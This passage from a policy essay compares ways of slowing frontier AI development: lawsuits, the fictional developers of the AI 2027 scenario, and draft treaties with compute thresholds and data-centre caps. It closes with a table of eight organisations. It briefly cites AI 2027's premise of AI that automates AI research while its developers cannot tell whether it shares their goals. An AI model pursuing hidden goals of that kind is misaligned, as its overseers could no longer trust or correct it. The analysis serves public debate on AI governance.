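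The September plaintiffs fear that four companies can slow AI down by agreeing to, while the November plaintiffs think that five companies will continue unless a court stops them. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because obeying a court order is different from making a private deal. Both lists contain only American companies, so Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek could carry on even if the November plaintiffs won everything they asked for. By the arithmetic above, the nearest of them would then reach the September frontier within five months.

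### One American company and one Chinese company

Forecasters can invent developers instead of choosing among real ones. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the leading American developer is OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent, both fictional. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they didn't want to single out an existing company. They assume that OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, and mostly keep them in the background. In the scenario, the Chinese government gathers researchers and computing power around DeepCent.

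This simplification makes the story much easier to follow. The scenario is mainly about what happens when AI automates AI research and its developers can't tell whether it shares their goals, and describing ten companies' research programmes would obscure that. With only two developers, the reader can see how a theft or breakthrough on one side changes the other's decisions. The scenario also doesn't become obsolete whenever a different company takes the lead.

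*AI 2027* hides the competition inside each country. In its scenario, OpenBrain could slow down for months before an American rival overtook it. In September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points, or about three weeks at the usual pace, so if Anthropic alone had slowed down, it would have lost the lead almost at once, whatever any Chinese company did. A reader who learned about the race from *AI 2027* could easily conclude that China is the only serious obstacle to caution.

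The scenario's single American developer also has a single attitude to safety, whereas the real developers received safety grades from C+ to F. It therefore matters a great deal which of them is ahead when a dangerous decision comes up, and the scenario can't show this. China's companies differ too, and whether Beijing would merge them depends on how much it wants AGI, which is disputed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues allow the number of actors to change. In one of their two endings, the American president makes five trailing companies give up their AGI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. So the scenario simplifies who the actors are now, but it is also partly a forecast that they will merge.

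### Treaties on superintelligence

Governments sign treaties on behalf of everyone in their territory. China's signature would bind Moonshot whether or not Moonshot agreed, so a treaty avoids much of the difficulty with long lists of companies. If every American and Chinese developer had stopped in September, the closest scored developer elsewhere would have been Mistral, about 17 months behind. Two governments could therefore gain far more time than the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments could, provided they could enforce the agreement and nobody moved chips and staff to a third country.

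Deciding what such a treaty should forbid is harder. In October 2025 a broad coalition signed a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Among the chief executives of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Z.ai's signed, although 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also did. The ban would not cover narrow systems or general systems that fall short of superintelligence. But nobody can predict exactly what a training run will produce, so inspectors would need something easier to measure.

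Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, offer a detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need supervision.
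- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips has to be in a monitored facility.
- Research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would make the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.

The limit on clusters is small because it follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could secretly break the training limit in a reasonable time with a cluster of the permitted size.

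Under this draft, training compute matters more than generality. Most narrow systems remain legal because they use little compute. The biology models in Epoch AI's database, for example, used at most about 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3.2 used about four times the limit, so training it would have been illegal, but people could keep using existing models. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for large narrow systems in fields it considered safe, and Scher and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

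The exceptions require somebody to judge whether a large system is really narrow, the same difficulty that the European Commission faced with its weather and chess models. A developer would have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one. The size limit also leaves many dangerous biological tools legal. That is reasonable for a treaty about superintelligence, but governments would need other rules for those tools.

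The treaty's ban on research has the widest scope. It would bind universities, individual scientists and small laboratories that have never released a model, as well as companies with large clusters. Without the ban, better methods would gradually make the fixed compute limit useless.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes a test that depends more on a system's properties. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that society can keep powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous, while Waymo's software acts on its own but only on the road. Aguirre also proposes capping training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit of Scher and colleagues and about twice the largest known training run. His approach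 would restrict far fewer useful systems, but autonomy and generality would be much harder for inspectors to measure than chips.

A cruder idea is for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that self-improving AI will need enormous additional capacity, so even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay. The limit would be fairly easy to check because power stations and cooling towers are hard to hide. However, it would not distinguish between narrow and general AI, so a data centre for weather forecasts would use up the same allowance as one for training a chatbot. Developers could also still use their existing computers for the most dangerous work.

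### The eight organisations on these lists

The last column assumes that the government concerned has joined the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Organisation | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Seoul commitments | Lawsuits of 2026 | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed, policy published | Both, through Google | No more large training runs |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | Neither | Same |
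| Mistral | F | Signed, no policy found | Neither | Same |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not graded | Not signed | Neither | Its research would probably be illegal |
| Isomorphic Labs | Not graded | Not a separate signatory | Not named, though Google is | Probably allowed, perhaps under supervision |
| Waymo | Not graded | Not a separate signatory | Not named, though Google is | Probably allowed as an exception |
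| NVIDIA | Not graded | Signed, policy published | Neither | Inspectors would track its chips |
| Palantir | Not graded | Not signed | Neither | Could keep using existing models |

Safe Superintelligence is on none of the voluntary lists, although its only declared product is superintelligence, which the draft treaty would forbid. The Future of Life Institute could hardly grade the company, since most of the institute's indicators concern released models and published policies. NVIDIA joined the Seoul commitments as a company that trains models, but the draft treaty would affect it much more as a seller of chips.
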